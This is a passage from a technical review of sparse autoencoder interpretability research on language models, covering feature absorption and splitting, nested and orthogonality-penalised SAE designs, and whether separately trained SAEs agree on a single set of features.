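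The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption lets an autoencoder reconstruct more with fewer latents. It worsened the language model's predictions less than one would guess from the variance figures. At higher L0, inserting the Matryoshka reconstruction into the model raised its prediction error about as much as inserting an ordinary one. Training the Matryoshka autoencoder took about 50% longer.

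Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss improved the model's predictions but brought back some of the absorption. The reduction in absorption therefore seems to come from the loss terms on the inner dictionaries, which is consistent with the labrador calculation.

These results have influenced public releases. The SAEBench collection includes Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2, which covers its Gemma 3 models.

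Nesting doesn't make the latents reproducible, however. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* retrains one of the SAEBench releases over seven rounds. After each round, the method keeps the smallest set of inner latents that accounts for 90% of the estimated influence on the model's next-token predictions. Only 197 latents were selected after both of the last two rounds. Even this overlap doesn't show that retraining produces the same latents, because the method copies the encoder directions of the selected latents into the next round and freezes them.

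### Feature hedging in the inner dictionaries

In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, an average of 22 active latents came from the innermost dictionary, which consists of the first 2,304 latents. Those 2,304 latents can't represent everything in ordinary text, so they are prone to a problem that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named in *Feature Hedging*. When a feature has no latent of its own, latents for correlated features take in part of its direction.

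Suppose the autoencoder has no latent for "running", which occurs on 30% of inputs with a dog and 5% of inputs without one. The decoder bias can add 0.05 of the "running" direction to every reconstruction. The squared error on dog inputs is then lowest if the "dog" latent adds the remaining 0.25, so the latent adds some "running" even when the dog isn't running. If "running" were equally common with and without dogs, the bias would supply all of it, and the "dog" latent's decoder column would contain only the "dog" direction.

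Hedging resembles the mixing caused by a low L0, except that the second concept has no latent. In the park example it had one, but the low L0 left no slot for it to fire. A wider dictionary reduces hedging because fewer features go without a latent, but it also makes absorption more likely. Narrow SAEs therefore tend to distort a general latent through hedging, and wide SAEs through absorption.

The outer levels of a Matryoshka SAE don't necessarily correct the inner ones, as the three-breed example shows. Suppose every dog is a labrador, poodle or terrier, the inner dictionary has one latent, and the outer dictionary adds three more. If the inner latent represents only "dog" and the outer latents represent the breed details, the total loss is 1.30 at λ = 0.1. If the inner latent's decoder column also includes a third of each breed's detail, the inner error falls from 1 to 0.667. The outer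 latents can still reconstruct every breed exactly, with slightly less activation, and the total loss falls to 0.98.

The "labrador" column must now subtract some poodle and some terrier to make up for the breeds mixed into "dog". Bussmann and colleagues measure unwanted mixing by the similarity between decoder columns, which would show no problem here because the "labrador" and "dog" columns are perpendicular. The first-letter absorption rate would also show no problem, because the "dog" latent fires on every dog.

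### When a split is worth describing

Nesting discourages splits whether or not they are useful. *Interpretability as Compression* uses minimum description length to decide which splits are worth having. Under this rule, an SAE's latents are a message from which someone else could rebuild the activations, and the best SAE is the one with the shortest message among those that reconstruct equally well.

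Each active latent needs B bits for its activation strength and log₂ M bits to identify it, where M is the width, so the message for one token takes at most roughly L0 × (B + log₂ M) bits. With 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits for a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. Sending the 768 numbers of the original activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1 but need about 2,006 bits, nearly all of them to identify the active latent. (The paper gives 13,993, which comes from multiplying B by log₂ M instead of adding them.) The rule therefore excludes the extreme splitting that a sparsity penalty alone would favour.

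For a more exact treatment, consider two yes-or-no features, A and B. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent version always has a lower L0. To find the length of the message, we need the entropy of each latent,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is the average number of bits needed to say whether a latent that fires on a fraction p of inputs is on.

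If features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, encoding them with two latents takes 0.938 bits per input. When the features are independent, they coincide on 1% of inputs and three latents take 0.954 bits, so the split takes more bits even though it lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. If they coincide on 5% of inputs, three latents take 0.859 bits, so the split saves bits. The break-even point is about 2.5%, where a quarter of each feature's occurrences coincide with the other feature.

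This seems like a sensible way to tell a useful "blue square" latent from a wasteful one, but for a general concept and its sub-case, the outcome depends on how the SAE is built. Suppose "animal" occurs on 10% of inputs and "bird" on half of those.

| Description | Bits per input | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", each described separately | 0.755 | 0.15 |
| "Bird" and "other animal" | 0.573 | 0.10 |
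| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is on | 0.569 | 0.15 |

*Interpretability as Compression* compares the last two descriptions and proves that the hierarchical one is never longer. But an ordinary SAE describes every latent separately, so only the first two are available, and the rule then favours absorption by a wide margin. Even when a hierarchical description is available, it saves less than 1% over absorption. Description length therefore gives more reason to build the hierarchy into the SAE than to expect ordinary training to produce one.

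The rule selects among SAEs that have already been trained. Researchers train SAEs with a range of widths and sparsity levels, keep those whose error is below a chosen threshold, and compare their description lengths. In the paper's experiment on images of handwritten digits, the selected SAE had latents for pen strokes, while sparser ones had latents for whole digits and denser ones had latents for small fragments. This result is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test a language model or measure absorption, and training many SAEs to keep one takes a lot of compute.

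### Giving each latent a parent

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the encoder. It arranges latents in layers and can assign each latent a parent from an earlier layer. A latent with a parent fires only if the parent fires, so a "labrador" latent whose parent is "dog" can't fire while "dog" is off. The layers also have separate limits on active latents, such as 26 and 6 for a two-layer SAE with an L0 of 32, so a "labrador" latent in the second layer doesn't take a slot from "dog" in the first. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer.

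Nobody knows the right tree in advance, so the method revises it during training. A latent that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens can move to another parent, preferably one that fires often or leaves a large error. Latents can also be at the root, where no parent restricts them. A "labrador" latent at the root could still absorb "dog", so the gate helps only where training has placed the latent under a suitable parent.

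On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and had lower reconstruction error. Their main drawback is that a latent assigned to the wrong parent may never fire, which wastes width. In one test, reassigning latents eliminated nearly all of these dead latents, but that test also used an extra loss to revive dead latents in every layer. In the main experiments, that loss applied only to the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

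The gate allows a child to fire only when its parent does, so their firing together is not evidence of a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* therefore adds a second test, in which a probe learns to predict when the child fires. To pass, both the parent's and the child's decoder columns must be among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe's direction. This excludes pairs such as the political latent that appeared to belong under a latent for time. More pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in other designs, though some still failed. However, the probe learns to predict the SAE's own latent, so a pair can pass even if the language model doesn't use the general concept.

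A matching-pursuit SAE selects the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. In principle, it could select a latent for "dog" first and then one for the breed. According to *Tree SAE*, matching-pursuit SAEs recovered a known hierarchy in artificial data, while Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct the same data.

On GPT-2 small, though, their decoder columns were more alike than those of TopK autoencoders, which is consistent with their higher absorption. The dog example suggests why. If "dog" and "labrador" are separate perpendicular directions, the first step removes only half of the input's squared length, while a combined latent would remove all of it. Choosing latents one at a time therefore still rewards the narrow, combined latent.

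### Penalising overlap

Another approach is to penalise overlap between decoder columns directly, since a combined "labrador" column overlaps with "dog" and with the other breeds. Till proposed a version of this as a test of whether SAEs find true features, and OrtSAE (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) develops it into a training method. As Jin and colleagues describe it, OrtSAE penalises the cosine similarity between each decoder column and its nearest neighbour.

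Jin and colleagues' own method, C²R, also takes account of how latents fire across a batch of inputs. For each latent, it computes the square root of the summed squares of its activations over the batch. Adding these values for two latents gives a penalty that can favour reusing a general latent, where L1 does not. Take a batch with 20 unspecified dogs and 5 labradors:

| Share of "dog" that "labrador" has taken over | L1 | Batch penalty |
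|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 7.24 |
| One third | 28.6 | 7.07 |
| All | 27.1 | 7.63 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when absorption is complete. Of the three cases, the batch penalty is highest when absorption is complete, but it is lowest when absorption is one third rather than zero.

This is why the theoretical guarantee for C²R is conditional. The batch penalty pushes back only when the absorbed share is above

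1 / (1 + √(A/B))

where A is the summed squared activation of the general latent on inputs without the narrow concept, and B is the same sum for the narrow concept's own detail. Among the absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues checked in trained SAEs, the median A/B was about 82, which puts the threshold near 10%, and 88% of pairs were above their threshold. If breed latents cover every dog, however, A is zero and the threshold is 100%. The batch penalty then never favours restoring "dog", so it can't prevent a complete split by itself.

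C²R also multiplies each pair's batch penalty by the squared cosine of their decoder columns. This factor is zero for perpendicular columns, so a pure "dog" latent and pure breed details incur no penalty, while the three combined breed latents do. C²R therefore discourages a complete split using the same idea as OrtSAE, penalising overlap between decoder columns, but it penalises overlap more when the latents fire often and strongly.

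Jin and colleagues trained four designs under the same conditions, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first three columns show averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. Higher is better only in the last two columns.

| Design | Absorption | Latents per letter | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Output score | Bias removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
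| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 | 0.035 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 | 0.117 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 | 0.086 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 | 0.105 |

The output score, also averaged over five runs, measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions, with 1 as a perfect score. The bias-removal score measures whether switching off a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession.

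Matryoshka SAEs clearly had the least absorption, which confirms Bussmann and colleagues' finding in a separate group's experiments. Their output was slightly less accurate. The intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so C²R's advantage on absorption is uncertain. The designs hardly differ in splitting. With 26 letters, one extra latent for a single letter raises the average by 0.04, so the range from 1.04 to 1.10 amounts to one or two latents.

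The low cosines for OrtSAE and C²R are weak evidence too, because both methods train on cosine similarity. C²R could also push apart latents for features whose directions really are similar, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge. But C²R adds little to the training time and works with other designs. Adding it to a TopK autoencoder lowered absorption from 0.27 to 0.08 without making the output less accurate.

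The room for improvement also depends on the model. For Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK had an absorption score of 0.147, and Matryoshka and C²R both lowered it to about 0.04. For Qwen3-8B, the score was already 0.007 with BatchTopK, and all four designs used the same number of latents per letter.

### Training on the model's predictions

All of these methods still train the SAE to reproduce activations, including any detail that later layers ignore. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained SAEs to preserve the language model's output. They replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model and minimised the KL divergence, which measures how much the resulting next-token probabilities differ from the original ones. They kept the language model fixed and retained the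 SAE's L1 penalty.

End-to-end training should remove only the splits over details that don't affect the model's predictions. If a labrador's breed doesn't affect them, an end-to-end SAE can represent the labrador with "dog" alone, while an ordinary SAE still gains by reconstructing the breed. If the breed does affect them, the end-to-end SAE has to represent both "dog" and the breed. A combined latent needs less activation than two separate ones, so the sparsity penalty still favors splitting.

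Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE and an end-to-end SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts. The ordinary SAE used 69.4 active latents per token, and the end-to-end SAE used 27.5. The end-to-end SAE's decoder columns were also less clustered, with the cosine similarity between a column and its nearest neighbour lower by 0.17 on average. The researchers took this as a sign of less splitting, but the evidence is indirect because clustering can fall for other reasons. The comparison also didn't test whether any general latent had survived.

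With the end-to-end SAE, the model's activations in later layers were much further from the original ones than with an ordinary SAE, so its latents may rely on computations that the model doesn't normally perform on such inputs. The latents also weren't robust to a change of random seed. A second version added the reconstruction error in later layers to the loss. It needed 36.8 active latents per token and followed the original computation much more closely, but its columns were only 0.04 less similar than those of the ordinary SAE. So much of the apparent reduction in splitting disappeared when the SAE had to preserve the model's later activations. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

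### Whether the hierarchy comes from the model

A training method can produce a "dog" latent even if the model has no "dog" direction. As with the meta-SAE, the same activations can come from a model with a "dog" direction or from one that gives each breed a single direction of its own. Matryoshka SAEs, Tree SAEs, OrtSAE and C²R train only on activations, so they would learn the same dictionary in both cases.

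Nested losses can create such a latent even when the directions overlap less than those of the three breeds, which have a cosine of ½. Suppose three equally common concepts never occur together, their directions have a cosine of 0.2, and the inner dictionary has one latent available for them. At λ = 0.1, using that latent for one concept gives a two-level loss of about 0.80. Pointing it at the average of all three gives 0.74, provided the outer dictionary has enough latents for the details. The SAE then has a parent latent for the three concepts whether or not the model processes them as a group. Overlap penalties have a similar bias, because they are lower for a dictionary with a shared direction and perpendicular details than for one with three similar directions.

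Models trained to play chess and Othello offer a partial check, because one can compare latents with the state of the board. Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on such models and found that the latents matched the known features about as well as those of other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. They caution that the models are small, with only 512 dimensions in the chess model. Still, the large advantage that Matryoshka SAEs had on first letters did not appear in these tests.

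For first-letter concepts, Matryoshka training seems to preserve something the model uses. A probe can find these concepts without an SAE, and ablation experiments have tied their directions to the model's spelling, so they are better evidence than an appealing family of latents. To test the same claim for a general latent that nobody knew to look for, one would have to change the activation along its direction and check that the model's behaviour changes in the same way across all the supposed sub-cases.

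## Whether there is a single correct set of features

Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model. They might then use the list to check claims about the whole model, for instance that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope assumes a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. Splitting casts doubt on both assumptions, because the list changes whenever someone trains a wider dictionary.

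### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it contains every feature needed to explain the model) and indivisible (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

A dictionary can have some of these properties and lack others. In the three-breed example, the breeds-only dictionary is complete, since it reconstructs every dog exactly, but each of its columns can be divided into "dog" and a breed detail. The dictionary with "dog" and three details is also complete, so completeness alone doesn't determine a single correct set. Leask and colleagues' stitching experiments suggest that narrow SAEs are incomplete, and their meta-SAEs suggest that the latents of wide SAEs are divisible. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist.

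### An ideal set of very specific features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return a model's "true features", and that the model often stores similar features close together. A "dog" latent would then summarize many breed features. If so, the exact width of an SAE would matter less than it seems to. Bricken and colleagues note that a small dictionary could still give a useful overview of a very large model.

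The best support for the conjecture comes from splits that nobody predicted, such as the latent for base64-encoded ASCII. It is hard to see why training would produce this latent unless the model's activations distinguished such text.

If the conjecture is right, latents should become more specific as width grows, until every true feature has a latent. Any further latents should stay unused or duplicate existing ones. SAEs trained from different random seeds should also agree more as their width approaches that point.

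In Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries, with an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder, splitting stops only when every ray that contains data has its own latent. An unlimited dictionary might therefore return a definite set of directions that reflects how the data are spread out, regardless of which directions the later layers use. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

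### General and narrow features together

Till proposed another reading of the same observations, in which the narrow latents are compounds of simpler features, such as "the" and "topology". Both readings are consistent with the narrow latents having similar decoder columns.

One reason to expect compounds is that, as with colours and shapes, a model needs far fewer directions if it adds one for the word to one for the subject than if every combination has its own. Fewer directions cause less interference. The sum can still produce sensible predictions because a language model exponentiates its scores to get probabilities, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. If "the" makes nouns ten times as likely and "topology" makes topological terms ten times as likely, the probability of "quotient" is multiplied by 100 before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

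This view implies that, in a hierarchy, the general "dog" feature and the narrow "labrador" feature are both real, and that the SAE's objective obscures the relation between them. Two results fit this view: Dorrell found that an L1 penalty would remove a perfect parent feature even if the model had one, and Matryoshka SAEs have succeeded in keeping general latents.

As width grows, ordinary SAEs should then add more combinations of the same parts, while SAEs trained with a better objective should keep finding the parts themselves. But many hierarchies fit the same data. For example, dogs can be grouped by breed, size or the work they do. A nested loss can therefore create a parent latent for concepts that the model never groups together.

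### No privileged decomposition

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) questions an assumption behind both of these views. Smith thinks there is good evidence for a weak claim, that networks often represent properties as directions. The strong claim is that any mechanism in a network can be usefully explained in terms of directions with specific functions. Smith points out that finding many such directions isn't strong evidence for this.

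Smith later wrote that the essay should have rejected the strong claim more confidently. One objection is that the claim leads to an infinite regress, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature comes to mean that concept. Smith thinks a representation gets its meaning from its function in the network, so researchers should use functions to understand representations, not the reverse.

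If the strong claim is true, a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE should also converge on a fixed set of features. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models, but Tang and colleagues found that SAEs recover most of the known directions in some artificial data. However, the features in those data were independent, and none was a sub-case of a more general concept.

A commenter asked how to distinguish a false strong claim from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith replied that a mechanism that has a clear function but doesn't break down into single directions would count against the claim, and cited Engels and colleagues' multidimensional features as an example.

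Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of SAE width is subjective, and they advise researchers to try several widths and use the one that suits the task. If there is no single correct set of features, latents should keep changing as SAEs widen. But poorly trained SAEs would show the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that no correct set exists.

### Dictionaries for two separately trained models

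Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random seed, along with a second dictionary of 4,096 latents. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons the same way.

They also found latents that resembled units reported in other models, such as neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-caps text. Such matches would be surprising if dictionary learning produced arbitrary directions.

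The comparison with neurons slightly favours the dictionaries, because each latent had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron only 512, and the best match tends to be closer when there are more candidates. The two models had the same architecture and training data, and Bricken and colleagues describe comparing such models as the most minimal test of universality. They suggest that some latents may have low correlations because the dictionaries split the same features differently or because the models learned different features.

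### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Comparing SAEs trained on the same model rules out the second explanation. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one to maximise the average similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

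By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss latents that researchers would find interpretable.

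With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some latents seem to recur reliably, while others almost never do.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked whether each latent had a close match in the other SAEs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but few latents were near that average. Many recurred in almost every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

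Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritize consistency across training runs and measure it systematically. With suitable design choices, their TopK autoencoders for language models reached 0.80 on a measure of average similarity between matched latents.

| Comparison | Test of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% of latents |
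| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Same test | 30% of latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Any decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 | Any decoder column with a cosine above 0.7 | 94% of latents |
| Song and colleagues, TopK autoencoders | Average similarity of matched latents | 0.80 |

These results disagree partly because the tests differ. If half the latents had a perfect match and the other half had matches with a similarity of 0.6, the average similarity would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass a threshold of 0.7. The kind of SAE also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which may partly explain their high figure.

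In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, wider SAEs agreed less with one another, which is the opposite of what the conjecture about true features predicts. But agreement increased with longer training, and the wider SAEs were trained on no more data than the narrow ones, so they may have been further from the best dictionary they could learn.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement. Allowing fewer latents to fire usually increases absorption, but in their experiments it increased agreement. They also found no absorption in the SAEs they trained, although they caution that the available measure may not suit SAEs trained on the output of an MLP.

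### Agreement on the wrong dictionary

Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't show that SAEs had found the model's features. In the three-breed example, well-trained SAEs would learn breed latents and no "dog" latent from every seed because they share an objective, even if the model did have a "dog" feature.

Results from different kinds of SAE suggest that this concern is justified. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learn the most consistent features across seeds, but they also had the most absorption in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, and they recovered fewer true directions than TopK autoencoders in Tang and colleagues' synthetic data.

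Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves but that may not be the best. Dorrell's idealised L1 problem has no inferior local optima when the dictionary is very wide. SAEs that reached that limit could therefore agree closely, but their shared dictionary would have one latent for every ray of data.

Song and colleagues used synthetic data to check that their consistency measure tracks how well SAEs recover the true features. This supports using the measure when the dictionary that the training objective favours matches the true features. When the features form a hierarchy, the two can differ, and consistency then measures only how reliably training finds the favoured dictionary.

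Agreement between SAEs can also come from shared starting weights. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Matches between SAEs for neighbouring layers in that collection may therefore partly result from the shared seed.

Interpretable latents don't show that an SAE has found the single correct set of features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights still produced latents with plausible descriptions. Those models had learned nothing from text, so the descriptions can't have reflected learned concepts.

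### Different splits with the same loss

Disagreement between seeds is ambiguous too, because different dictionaries can be equally good. Suppose an SAE has only two latents for the three breeds. One seed might produce a latent for labradors and another for poodles and terriers together. A second seed might produce a latent for poodles and another for labradors and terriers together. Both dictionaries have an average loss of 0.46 at λ = 0.1, so neither is better under the training objective.

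Comparing decoder columns would not reveal this disagreement. The "labrador" and "labrador or terrier" columns have a cosine similarity of 0.87, mostly because both contain "dog", and the same is true of "poodle" and "poodle or terrier". With a threshold of 0.7, all the latents would count as shared even though the dictionaries group the breeds differently.

Two dictionaries can represent a feature with several dimensions equally well without sharing any latents. In four dimensions, for example, one dictionary could contain the directions along the four axes, and another could contain four perpendicular vectors whose entries are all ½ or −½. If each also includes the opposite directions, both can reconstruct every point in the space, and they have the same average loss when the activations vary equally in all directions. But the cosine similarity between a direction from one dictionary and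 a direction from the other is always ½ or −½, so a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their GPT-2 SAEs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The decoder columns of unstable latents still occupied similar regions of activation space across seeds. A classifier trained to recognise unstable columns in one SAE worked about as well on the columns of another. SAEs trained on synthetic data with known low-dimensional features also recovered the right region but divided it differently for each seed.

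However, the regions in GPT-2 are large: the unstable columns effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, which would be about 450 to 500 of the 768 in GPT-2 small. Two random subspaces of that size would account for roughly 60% of each other's variance, so some overlap is expected. The classifier gives better evidence of shared structure because it also has to distinguish unstable columns from the others in the same SAE.

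### Where the dictionaries disagree

Stable and unstable latents also differ in how often they fire and what they respond to. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings.

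Unstable latents also contribute less to the model's predictions. They fire less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* reports a similar concentration of disagreement. The experiments compared dictionaries trained with five seeds at each of two widths for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a small model trained on children's stories. The weakest latents, which together held about 10% of the activation energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the difference between dictionaries, while the strongest, which held half the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29%.

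These findings suggest that different SAEs represent many of the same common patterns but differ more in how they divide up the rest. That fits the idea that the finest splits are somewhat arbitrary. But rare latents also receive fewer training examples, so some of these differences could disappear with more training.

### Whether sibling latents have different effects

If a split follows a distinction that the model uses, the resulting latents should affect its output differently. The obvious measure is to remove each latent's contribution and compare how the output changes across many inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* shows why this measure is misleading for latents that came from one split. If the later layers respond linearly, the similarity between the effects of latents j and k is

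ρ(j, k) · cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)

Here ρ is the latents' activation similarity, and the matrix J describes how a change in activation changes the output. Latents for separate breeds never fire together, so ρ is zero and the product is zero. Their effects would appear unrelated even if their directions were identical.

The second factor is more informative because it compares the effects of the two directions themselves. Suppose the "labrador" and "poodle" columns each contain equal amounts of "dog" and a breed detail. If only "dog" affects the output, both columns change it in the same way and the cosine is 1. If only the breed details affect the output, and their effects are perpendicular, the cosine is 0. If "dog" and the two details all have equally strong, mutually perpendicular effects, the cosine is ½.

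Bricken and colleagues' split latents favoured different next tokens, but this doesn't show that the model has a separate feature for each latent. For example, the effect of the base64 latent for digits could be the sum of two simpler effects: base64 text makes both letters and digits likely, and any digit token makes another digit token unlikely. An effect that can't be explained as a sum of simpler effects would be better evidence of a separate feature.

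Experiments that switch off one latent at a time show that many latents affect the model's output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* tested latents in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose directions favoured a coherent group of tokens. Switching one off changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. The change was only 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents that fired at the same position.

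The size of this gap is hard to interpret. The comparison latents had decoder columns of similar length, but the experiment didn't match them on activation strength. Each tested latent was at its peak activation in one of its strongest examples, while its comparison latent only had to be active there. The experiment also didn't compare latents from the same split.

The "short" latent in *A is for Absorption* is better evidence that a model uses a general direction, because the latent's effect on spelling disappeared without the "starts with S" direction. This result supports the view that general and narrow features can both be real, although it covers only one word.

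### Working without a unique set of latents

Splitting can lower the scores of single latents. This may be one reason that fewer latents passed the attention tests in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* for Llama-3.1-8B than for the Gemma 2 models. A latent passes one of these tests if it would make an attention head concentrate almost all its attention on ten other latents. About 54% of latents passed this test in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

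The paper argues that two latents may represent a single direction x as αx and (1 − α)x, where α is between 0 and 1. An attention score is proportional to the direction's length, so the two latents get fractions α and 1 − α of the original score. If x would have scored 10 and α is 0.4, the latents score 4 and 6, and a threshold of 8 would exclude both.

This derivation leaves out a step. The actual test rescales every direction to a standard length before computing its score. Rescaling αx and (1 − α)x gives the same result as rescaling x, so this kind of split wouldn't lower the scores. A split could still lower them if each narrow latent also contained a detail that the attention head ignores. For example, a direction with equal amounts of "dog" and a breed detail would get 71% of the score of "dog" alone. The test also makes each latent compete for attention with every other latent in the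 dictionary, so the test is harder to pass with a wider SAE, even without splitting.

Adding related latents together before measuring their effect avoids some of these problems. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers did this in attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the model's output on a particular prompt. They grouped related latents into "supernodes" and treated each group as one part of the computation.

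The dog example shows why grouping helps. On a labrador, one dictionary may activate "dog" and a breed detail, while another activates a single combined latent. Either way, the dog-related latents together contribute g + b₁, so a statement about the effect of the whole group holds for both dictionaries. But the group's total isn't enough to tell whether the effect comes from "dog" or from the breed detail. Someone also still has to decide which latents belong together.

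Gerasimov and colleagues tried to build a more reproducible dictionary. They pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often across seeds. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on the SAEBench tests. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did much worse.

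During further training, some latents in the reproducible dictionary drifted towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less stable directions can help reconstruction and are not just random errors. Selecting for stability can't recover a general latent that the objective removes in every run.
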